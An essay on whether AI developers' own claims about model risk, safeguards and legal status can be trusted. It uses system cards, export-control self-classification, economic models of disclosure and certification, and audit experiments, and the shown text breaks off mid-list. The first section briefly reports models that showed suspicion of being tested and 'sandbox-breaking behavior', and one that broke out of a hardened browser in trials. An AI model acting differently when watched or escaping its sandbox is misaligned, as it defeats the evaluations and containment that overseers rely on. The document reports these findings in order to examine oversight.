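# Can AI developers' own statements about model risk and regulatory status be trusted without independent verification?

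## What AI developers declare about their models, and who can check it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish self-assessments of what their models can do, how dangerous they are, how well their safeguards work, and which laws apply to them. Independent verification is a check of these self-assessments by someone who can see the evidence behind them and whom the developer does not control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so they depend on what the developer has chosen to release.

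Suppose a cloud company wants to offer a new model to customers, some of them abroad. The developer sends a document stating that the model is below the developer's danger threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons and is free of export controls. The cloud company can run the model and prompt it, but it has only a summary of the developer's tests and no staff who could judge an experiment on weapons biology. It also does not know how much computing power the developer used to train the model, which can determine the model's export category. It must either trust the developer's statements and host the model or turn the business down. Customers, insurers and regulators are often in the same position. All of them are relying parties, meaning people or bodies that must act on a developer's statement.

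### Four kinds of statement

A developer's assurance covers what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and which legal category it falls into. It also includes the claim, usually unstated, that the model on offer is the one the developer tested.

Developers describe their models' capabilities and safeguards mainly in two documents. In a system card, published with a model, the developer reports its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Risk reports are recent; Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot version, and METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes its case on misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong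 covert capabilities, followed by a list of limitations and an overall rating. Both documents build on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

| Statement | Who makes it, and where | Evidence behind it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | The developer, in a system card or risk report | Tests for dangerous capabilities; expert judgement | Summary scores; how the public version behaves with its safeguards on |
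| Safeguards: how well the protections work | The developer, in the same documents | Attempts to break the protections; monitoring and incident records | Summary scores; the results of the outsider's own attempts |
| Legal category: which laws and export controls apply | The developer or another exporter, in compliance documents and contracts | Training records, technical specifications, a reading of the law | The conclusion, seldom the figures |
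| Identity: whether the model supplied is the model tested | The developer, in system cards and product pages; cloud hosts repeat it | Version records, settings, rules for routing requests | A model name and the answers it returns |

Safeguard figures can look more precise than they are. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to get a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the prompts, a reader cannot tell how hard the attempts were or whether a determined attacker would do better. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers making such claims typically withhold the jailbreak set and omit the rubric they used to score the answers.

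A developer may state its legal position in a compliance document such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, describing it as an account of how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework's processes apply to "covered models" that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models in internal use. Whether a law covers a model can depend on facts that only the developer holds, such as training compute.

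A developer's other statements about a hosted model depend on the model's identity, because a test result carries over only if the weights (the numbers that training produces), the safeguards and the access settings are the same, and often they are not. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than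 the one Anthropic released. OpenAI noted that some of its hacking scores for Astra reflect a special access tier and not the default product. All of these differences are public, but a customer would have had little chance of noticing them if the companies had kept quiet.

### From a test to a stated risk level

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, or help a person do it, for example by mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail how the company uses the results of such tests to assign a risk level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, but the company still used the 2025 framework's thresholds for Astra that September. The procedure in the 2025 version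 is as follows.

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It sets thresholds. In cybersecurity a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. It is "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone.
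3. Staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a warning sign. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a skilled attacker might get round the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
4. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts at misuse, laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders.
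5. For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the risk that remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI describes its choice of level as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, and no formula converts the scores into a level. It brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and it can find suitable ones. Anthropic's ratings also depend on judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after a run of incidents, even though it maintained that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people inside the company had argued on both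 sides.

OpenAI followed this procedure with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company rated Astra Critical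 on 1 September, the first of its models at that level, and released it two days later with stronger protections.

The rating delayed OpenAI's release by weeks, which is some reason to believe it. The release could go ahead because OpenAI separately stated that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a conclusion that matched its commercial interest. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). They argue that outsiders can reproduce the evidence least often for normative claims, which are the ones that justify releases.

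The reliability of test results also depends on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

### How exporters classify their own goods

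Export control has long relied on the seller's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its control list assigns each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the controls that apply. Exporters use this code and the destination to work out whether they need a licence. Some entries cover even ordinary goods, such as magnetic compasses, which fall under the entry for marine equipment, according to *6 Common Errors in Applying the EAR99 Classification* (2022) from ECTI, a training company for exporters.

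An item that is subject to the export rules but matches no entry on the list is EAR99. Exporters seldom need a licence for EAR99 goods, though they may need one if the shipment is going to an embargoed country, a restricted buyer or a prohibited use such as chemical weapons. There is no list of EAR99 items, so an exporter assigns the label by ruling out every ECCN. It normally does this itself, which is called self-classification. ECTI points out that exporters have a financial motive to reach the EAR99 label quickly, because it is the least controlled category and a short analysis saves time and money.

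Under BIS's *Part 748*, which covers applications, an exporter "may ask" for an official classification. The request is optional for most goods, but certain encryption products must go through BIS before they qualify for a particular licence exception. An exporter that asks must supply the technical specifications and propose a classification, so the official ruling starts from the exporter's own description.

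In May 2026 the same regulations still contained a provision that let a developer ask BIS to confirm that its model fell outside ECCN 4E091, the entry for the weights of advanced models. The developer had to show that training the model had taken fewer computing operations than would be needed to match the most capable openly published model. BIS had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the rule that created this entry. The provision is still relevant here because the developer's own records are the main evidence of how many operations a training run took.

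### Three ways a statement can be wrong

A developer can believe what it publishes and still be wrong, as Anthropic was in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so the problem did not show up in the usual review channels. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, that did not consider these platforms. After discovering the problem, it had another model search the transcripts, and staff then read 62 high-risk conversations that came neither from its own teams nor from planned tests. They found no clearly concerning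 misuse. Anthropic still corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other problems of the same kind existed.

Small errors are more common and less alarming. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 records that the company had wrongly described which part of a public puzzle benchmark it had used in training. An outsider could hardly have discovered either mistake. The public knows of them because Anthropic looked for errors and published what it found, and outsiders cannot count the errors that a developer has missed or has not disclosed.

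Other statements are so vague that no result would clearly contradict them. The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 put the model below Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons. thezvi agreed with that decision but asked what higher score would have changed it, and asked the same about the threshold for cyberattacks. Developers can also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web. Both phrases leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. Such vagueness may reflect real scientific uncertainty, and a developer can be vague in good faith, but people relying on the statement still have nothing they can check.

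Misrepresentation is different because the developer knows that the statement is false, or leaves out something that it knows would change the reader's mind. It might report the scores of a specially prepared version as those of the product, or mention only the tests that went well. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from public documents whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. An error and a misrepresentation may be worded identically. For example, a customs form that labels a controlled sensor EAR99 looks the same whether the firm misread the list or knew the label was wrong. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what people inside the firm knew.

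### Why developers do not simply publish everything

Developers have some sound reasons not to release all their evidence, even though doing so would let anyone check it. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic said it redacted text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information with too little public benefit to justify it. A full protocol for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, is partly a guide to making one. Anthropic's technical staff and some external reviewers could see the redacted text, and the company asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

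General readers also have to accept the redactions without being able to check them. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August 2026 report. The Next Web reported that a Claude model asked by Anthropic to review the draft wrote that the incident was among the most informative about how the company's models behave, and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

The expertise needed to check developers' claims is also scarce. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Few people outside the field could judge whether that estimate is sound or how much danger 15 days represents. Evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra within three weeks of release because it had updated some of the alignment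 tests (OpenAI, 2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They would prefer outside auditors to examine the confidential evidence under secure conditions, and to keep doing so as the systems change.

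## What economic theory says about believing a seller

For more than fifty years, economists have studied sellers who know more than their buyers, mostly through examples such as used cars, insurance and boxes of fruit. Their models explain when a seller profits from telling the truth. A reader can use them to ask whether AI developers are in that position, but not to determine whether a particular developer is honest.

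### How honest sellers lose their market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

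Akerlof's numerical example shows that this process can leave no market at all. In the example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 50% more. If both sides could see the quality, they would trade, because every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. When buyers cannot see it, a price of 1 attracts only sellers whose cars have a quality below 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, which is less than the price. At any other price, the average car on offer is also worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

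Akerlof used the lemons model to describe the costs of dishonesty. Cheated buyers lose money, and legitimate businesses close when customers cannot distinguish them from the cheats. An AI developer that spends months on safeguards faces a similar problem if a rival can publish an equally reassuring system card without doing the work. Customers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay the careful developer more. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental test of the lemons model on AI systems, notes that suppliers can highlight favorable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks.

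AI is in one respect a harder case than used cars. Someone who buys a bad used car bears the loss and so has a reason to pay for quality. But if a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so a customer might not pay extra for a safer model even if they could tell which model was safer.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sellers of good products want to prove their products' quality, and this can keep the market from failing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions every seller ends up disclosing everything, a result economists call "unravelling".

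Grossman's example is a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and is allowed to be vague but not to lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because that brings the highest price. The fullest box among the silent sellers then holds at most 99, so its owner also gains by speaking up. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from speaking. A sensible buyer therefore treats silence as a sign that the box is empty, and takes "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

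Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and chooses which to show. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavorable, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, so the salesman can do no better than to show everything.

This argument depends on several conditions, and for AI most of them fail or hold only in part. If they all held, a law against lying would be enough. A developer that left out its biological weapons results would suffer as much as one that published bad results, so it would have no reason to leave them out.

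- Outsiders can verify what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score can be like the oranges if outsiders have the test and the model. OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to the doctor's claim.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing. This fails for AI, because a full test protocol may help an attacker or a competitor.
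- The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that it does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so developers do not fully know the quality of their own models.
- Buyers notice when something is missing. Milgrom assumes that a buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." A customer of an AI developer usually has no idea how many tests the developer ran.
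- Buyers draw the skeptical conclusion and act on it. Whether real people do so is a question for experiments.

When these conditions fail, silence can have an innocent explanation. A developer that publishes no result for a test may have found a danger, may be withholding details that would help people misuse the model, or may never have run the test. Treating every missing result as a failure would penalize careful developers along with dangerous ones, but if buyers excuse every missing result, developers can conceal bad ones. Developers also have less reason to test for dangers if buyers judge an untested model less harshly than one that failed.

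Milgrom's model suggests a partial remedy. A complete list of a developer's tests, even with some results redacted, would make selective reporting much easier to spot. In one version of the model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's results, and the salesman reports the best ones. The buyer is not misled, because he knows how many results there were. Similarly, if a developer runs 40 comparable tests and reports the best 10, a reader can infer that the other 30 came out no better than the worst of the 10, but only if the reader knows about all 40.

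In practice, unravelling often stops partway. *When Life Gives You AI* reports that under voluntary nutrition labelling, makers of good products disclose but makers of bad ones often do not, while mandatory labels reveal the unfavorable facts. Grossman warned that the result does not hold when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about its policy conclusion that disclosure laws are unnecessary.

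### Reporting to an enforcer

A developer that reports to a regulator faces different incentives, because the regulator can investigate and fine it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who report their own harmful acts, as firms do with environmental violations. Without self-reporting, the authority examines people at random, and someone commits the act if the benefit at least equals the expected penalty (the chance of examination times the sanction).

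Kaplow and Shavell then let people confess, pay a smaller fixed sanction and escape examination. Confessing makes sense if the fixed sanction is no larger than the expected penalty for staying silent. For example, with a 10% chance of examination and a $1 million sanction, a violator would confess if the fixed sanction were $100,000 or less. If the authority sets the fixed sanction equal to the expected penalty, people commit harmful acts as often as before, but the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess.

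This argument for self-reporting depends on the authority also carrying out checks. If it never examined anyone, the expected penalty for silence would be zero and nobody would confess and pay a penalty. In the best scheme that Kaplow and Shavell found, the authority examines people who report no harm more often than anyone else. An AI regulator following this scheme would spend most of its effort on developers that report low risk, since a developer that admits to a serious risk has already given the regulator what it needs.

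Kaplow and Shavell also considered why people misreport in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, people may underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the sanction, and some know from their circumstances that detection is unlikely. Others, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance, do not know they have anything to report. Anthropic was in much the same position while its biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms, because it had not yet found the problem and could not have reported it, however large the penalty.

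### How large a penalty has to be

For a developer that does know the truth, the same reasoning gives a simple test. Honesty pays when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the misstatement:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Two real ceilings show how much depends on F. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The other numbers in this example are assumptions:

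- Gain: a false statement lets the developer release a model a month early, which brings $50 million in extra profit.
- Turnover: $20 billion a year, so that 3% comes to $600 million.
- Detection: a 25% chance.
- Enforcement: the misstatement counts as one violation, and the authority imposes the maximum fine.
- Motive: the developer cares only about money and weighs no consequence except the fine.

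| | $1 million ceiling | 3% of turnover ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty at 25% detection | $250,000 | $150 million |
| Detection chance needed if the developer keeps the gain | No chance is high enough | 8.3% |
| Detection chance needed if detection also cancels the gain | 98% | 7.7% |

Under the $1 million ceiling, the developer would gain $49 million by lying even if it were certain to be caught. The last row follows a formula in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), in which a misreporting party collects its gain only if nobody catches it. Honesty then pays when p × (G + F) is at least G, provided that true and false reports cost the same to prepare. The paper concludes that checks need not be frequent or perfect to keep people honest. The table supports this conclusion only for the larger penalty.

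A ceiling on fines set as a percentage of turnover can also be too low to deter misstatements. With a 3% ceiling, the chance of detection must be at least the gain as a share of turnover, divided by 3%. If a misstatement is worth 1% of turnover, the authority must catch one in three. If it is worth more than 3%, no detection rate is enough. This could easily happen with a young company that has little revenue and a lot of investment depending on its next model.

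Enforcers also make mistakes, both missing violations and punishing the innocent. Kaplow and Shavell showed that deterrence weakens in proportion to the sum of these two error rates, because people have less reason to comply if they might be punished anyway. If examinations miss 20% of false statements and wrongly condemn 10% of true ones, the penalty is only 70% as effective as it would be without errors. Under the 3% ceiling, the regulator would then have to examine about 12% of statements instead of 8.3%.

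### Certifiers who gain by revealing little

Developers who want buyers to believe them can pay an outside body to vouch for them, but that body has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns a seller's quality and then chooses how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it still captures a large share of the value of the trade.

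*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a certifier earns money from a certificate that contains no information. Each seller privately knows the probability that its product is of high quality, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers pay the square of the probability they assign to high quality. With no certifier, they assume the average probability of one half and pay 0.25. A certifier then offers a certificate to any seller who pays a fee of 0.25. Buyers assume that any uncertified product is of the lowest quality, so every seller except the worst pays the fee. Buyers still know only that the average certified product has a one-half chance of being of high quality, so they still pay 0.25, and the certifier's fee takes all the sellers' revenue.

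Celik and Strausz then distinguish what a seller already knows from what only new testing would reveal. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller knows by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one the seller chose. But it supplies too little new testing, and in their numerical example none at all. An informative test is worth most to sellers who expect to pass it. If the certifier offers a good test to sellers who doubt they will pass, at a price they will accept, confident sellers will want the same deal, and the certifier can no longer charge them as much. This matters for AI because developers are themselves unsure what their models can do, and an evaluator that only passed on a developer's own beliefs would not reduce that uncertainty.

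Certifiers that reveal little are common in ordinary commerce. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which awards pass/fail safety labels, typically keeps the exact test results confidential. The paper also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost.

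Changing how certifiers charge does not necessarily help. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed inflated credit ratings on fees that rose with the rating, and reformers proposed flat fees. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) found that a profit-seeking certifier limited to a flat fee would disclose less, putting weaker and stronger sellers in the same category so that all of them found the fee worth paying. In the model, profits and the efficiency of trade stay the same but buyers learn less, which is a caution for proposals about who should pay AI auditors and how. The model assumes that the certifier applies its disclosure rule honestly, so it cannot show how much bias a flat fee would remove.

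Other results are more favorable to certifiers. Lizzeri found that competition between them can lead to full disclosure. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to make better products, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, a regulator can sometimes increase the information in a market by making a certifier's test less informative, because more sellers are then willing to take it and publish the result.

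Stahl and Strausz (2017) even found an advantage in having the seller pay for certification. If sellers normally buy certificates, buyers can suspect that a seller without one has something to hide. If buyers pay instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier gains by keeping the market opaque.

For AI, this advantage depends on buyers noticing that an audit is missing and caring about it. Brundage and colleagues fear that buyers won't. If audits are voluntary, responsible developers may bear the cost while the weakest companies avoid scrutiny, which is the problem Akerlof described. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility of exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes its findings. More developers might take part if they had such a clause, but the public could hold a withdrawal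 against a developer only if it knew the evaluation had begun.

### How much a clean report should reassure

The value of a favorable self-assessment depends on how often a dangerous model would receive one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 30% of new models are dangerous in some specified way, that the developer's tests miss 20% of the dangerous ones, and that they raise a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. A developer that reports honestly gives a clean report whenever its tests find nothing. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is then

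(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 = 8.7%

Of 1,000 hypothetical models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. Clean reports go to 60 of the dangerous models and 630 of the safe ones, so 60 of the 690 models with clean reports, or 8.7%, are dangerous.

Now suppose the developer biases its results by stopping tests early, explaining away worrying scores or reporting a weaker version of the test, so that 60% of dangerous models get a clean report. Clean reports then go to 180 dangerous models and the same 630 safe ones, and the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises to 22.2%. That is still below the 30% chance before the report, so even a biased report is useful to a reader who knows roughly how biased it is. *The Watchtower Imperative (2026)* calls self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety, which is fair if "ensuring" means making certain.

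An auditor could respond in two ways. The first is to rerun the developer's own tests and report the results honestly. If the tests give the same answers each time, this exposes the 120 dangerous models that the developer had persuaded itself or others not to flag. The 60 models the tests miss remain undetected, and the chance of danger returns to 8.7%.

Alternatively, the auditor could use separate tests that have the same error rates but whose errors are independent of the developer's. These tests would pass 20% of the 180 dangerous models, or 36, and 90% of the 630 safe models, or 567. Of the 603 models that pass both the developer's and the auditor's tests, 36 would be dangerous, or 6.0%.

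| Evidence | Dangerous models still clean | Safe models still clean | Chance that a clean model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Shaded report | 180 | 630 | 22.2% |
| Shaded report, auditor reruns the same tests | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Shaded report, auditor uses separate tests | 36 | 567 | 6.0% |
| Honest report, auditor uses separate tests | 12 | 567 | 2.1% |

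Rerunning the developer's tests corrects a dishonest report but adds nothing to an honest one, because the rerun misses the same dangers. Separate tests can find dangers that an honest developer missed, but they produce 63 more false alarms in this example. How much they help depends on how often they miss the same dangerous models as the developer's tests. If the auditor's tests miss 60% of the dangerous models that the developer's tests miss, and still miss 20% overall, the chance after a shaded report is 7.8% instead of 6.0%. Auditors who use the same public benchmarks as the developer, or who learned their methods at the same companies, may be closer to that case.

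The example matches two weaknesses that Brundage and colleagues see in internal evaluation. Developers' limited understanding of their own systems accounts for the 20% miss rate when they are honest, and misaligned incentives raise it to 60%. *The Watchtower Imperative* similarly distinguishes between commercial incentives, blind spots that come from familiarity, and gaps in what the tests cover.

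These figures also illustrate Akerlof's argument. Suppose half of developers report honestly, half shade their reports, and readers cannot tell which is which. Any clean report then leaves a 16% chance of danger. If readers knew the developer was honest, the chance would be 8.7%. The honest developer is therefore treated as nearly twice as risky as it should be, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for a credible audit.

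### Reasons to believe a developer anyway

The deterrence example counted only the fine, but a developer's largest loss may be its reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models sellers who keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future prices above their costs, as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989). Even with the fine capped at $1 million, if a proven misstatement would also cost the developer $300 million in lost business, honesty pays once the chance of detection exceeds about 17%, and almost all of the deterrence would come from customers.

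Akerlof described several institutions that work in this way. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Repeat dealing also helps. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay. Large AI developers deal with the same cloud hosts, governments and business customers year after year, and have a lot to lose.

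Reputation protects customers only against faults that somebody eventually discovers. Buyers soon notice if a model writes worse code than its maker promised, but they may never learn that it would have given useful help to a bioweapons programme, because very few of them will ask it for such help. The first public evidence could be an attack.

Liability can partly make up for what buyers cannot see. Grossman showed that when buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down, a seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers will rightly suspect a seller who offers less. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss shows confidence in winning without explaining any past cases. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for specified losses that its model causes. This works best for modest harms with a clear cause, because a developer might be unable to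 pay for harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, and investigators might struggle to trace an attack to one model.

Employees make detection more likely, because a false statement about a major test usually requires several people to keep quiet. If 20 people know the truth and each has an independent 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 33%, well above the 17% needed in the reputation example. Colleagues' chances of speaking out are not really independent, however. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close teams censor their own doubts and explain away warnings together. Whistleblowers are therefore a better safeguard against a lie that staff recognise than against an error they all share.

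Developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do. They have the weights, the training records and the people who built the system, so their tests may be better than anything an auditor can run. In the Bayesian example, an auditor with separate tests but poor access might miss 60% of dangerous models. After a shaded report, that audit would lower the chance of danger only from 22.2% to 16%, still well above the 8.7% that follows an honest report with no audit. To get below 8.7%, the auditor would have to miss fewer than 30% of dangerous models, and for that it would probably need to see much of what the developer's own testers see.

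## Experiments on self-reports and paid auditors

The Bayesian example in the last section used invented error rates, but researchers have measured real ones in other industries. In Norway and in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental regulators randomly varied how they checked firms. Researchers then compared what firms or their auditors reported with what independent visitors found. A laboratory game also tested whether people treat silence as bad news.

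### Norwegian importers that checked themselves

Before 2007, the Norwegian environmental protection agency spent almost nothing on enforcing its rules about hazardous substances in manufactured goods. It then started a programme aimed at the roughly 2,000 firms that imported electronics, toys, construction products and similar goods from Asia. The agency could check at most about 250 firms a year. It grouped the firms by type of business, size and potential harm, and within each group chose at random which firms to check and how. Telle (2013) analysed the results in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*.

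The working paper that preceded the article, Telle (2012), covers 534 audits in three annual rounds. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its knowledge of the rules, the substances in its products and its handling of hazardous waste. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and mailed it in. Agency staff then judged whether each form showed a violation.

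Firms were randomly assigned to an official visit or a self-audit, so the two groups should have been breaking the rules about equally often. The forms showed at least one violation at 54% of the firms that officials visited and 30% of those that audited themselves. The working paper describes this as 80% fewer violators in self-audits, but its figures show a 44% reduction. The 80% is how much higher the rate was in visits than in self-audits.

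The gap does not prove that firms lied. Telle acknowledges that some may not have known the rules, and that the two kinds of audit may have detected different violations. The agency also did not record how serious the violations were, so the ones firms left out might have been mostly trivial.

Some firms went through a second audit a year after their first. Violations turned up at 26% of firms that the agency had audited the year before, compared with 41% of firms that it had not. A visit lowered the later violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12, so even filling in a form seems to have had some effect, perhaps by teaching firms the rules or warning them that the agency was watching.

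A letter announcing more frequent audits had no such effect. Violations were slightly more common among firms that received it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms saw little reason to comply before they were caught, because the agency usually answers a first violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to cooperate. Under the deterrence formula, raising the chance of detection deters few violations if the penalty on first detection is close to zero. An AI law that let developers correct their first false statement without a penalty could have the same weakness, however often the regulator checked.

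### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

One of Telle's suggestions was to make firms hire consultants to approve their self-audits. Gujarat had used a similar system since 1996, when its High Court required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

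The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

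Audits were priced low enough to suggest that some auditors were not taking measurements at all. Plants in the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

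Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They kept 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

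1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and not from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
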